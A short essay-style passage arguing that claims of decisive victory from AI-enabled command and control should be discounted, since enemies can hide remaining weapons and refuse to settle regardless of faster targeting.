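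Claims that AI-enabled command and control will bring victory should be discounted more than claims about its other benefits. The record of network-centric warfare is only a small part of the reason, since bombing campaigns had been disappointing their planners for decades before the idea appeared. An enemy that loses most of its visible weapons can still hide the rest and refuse to settle, and faster targeting does little to change that.
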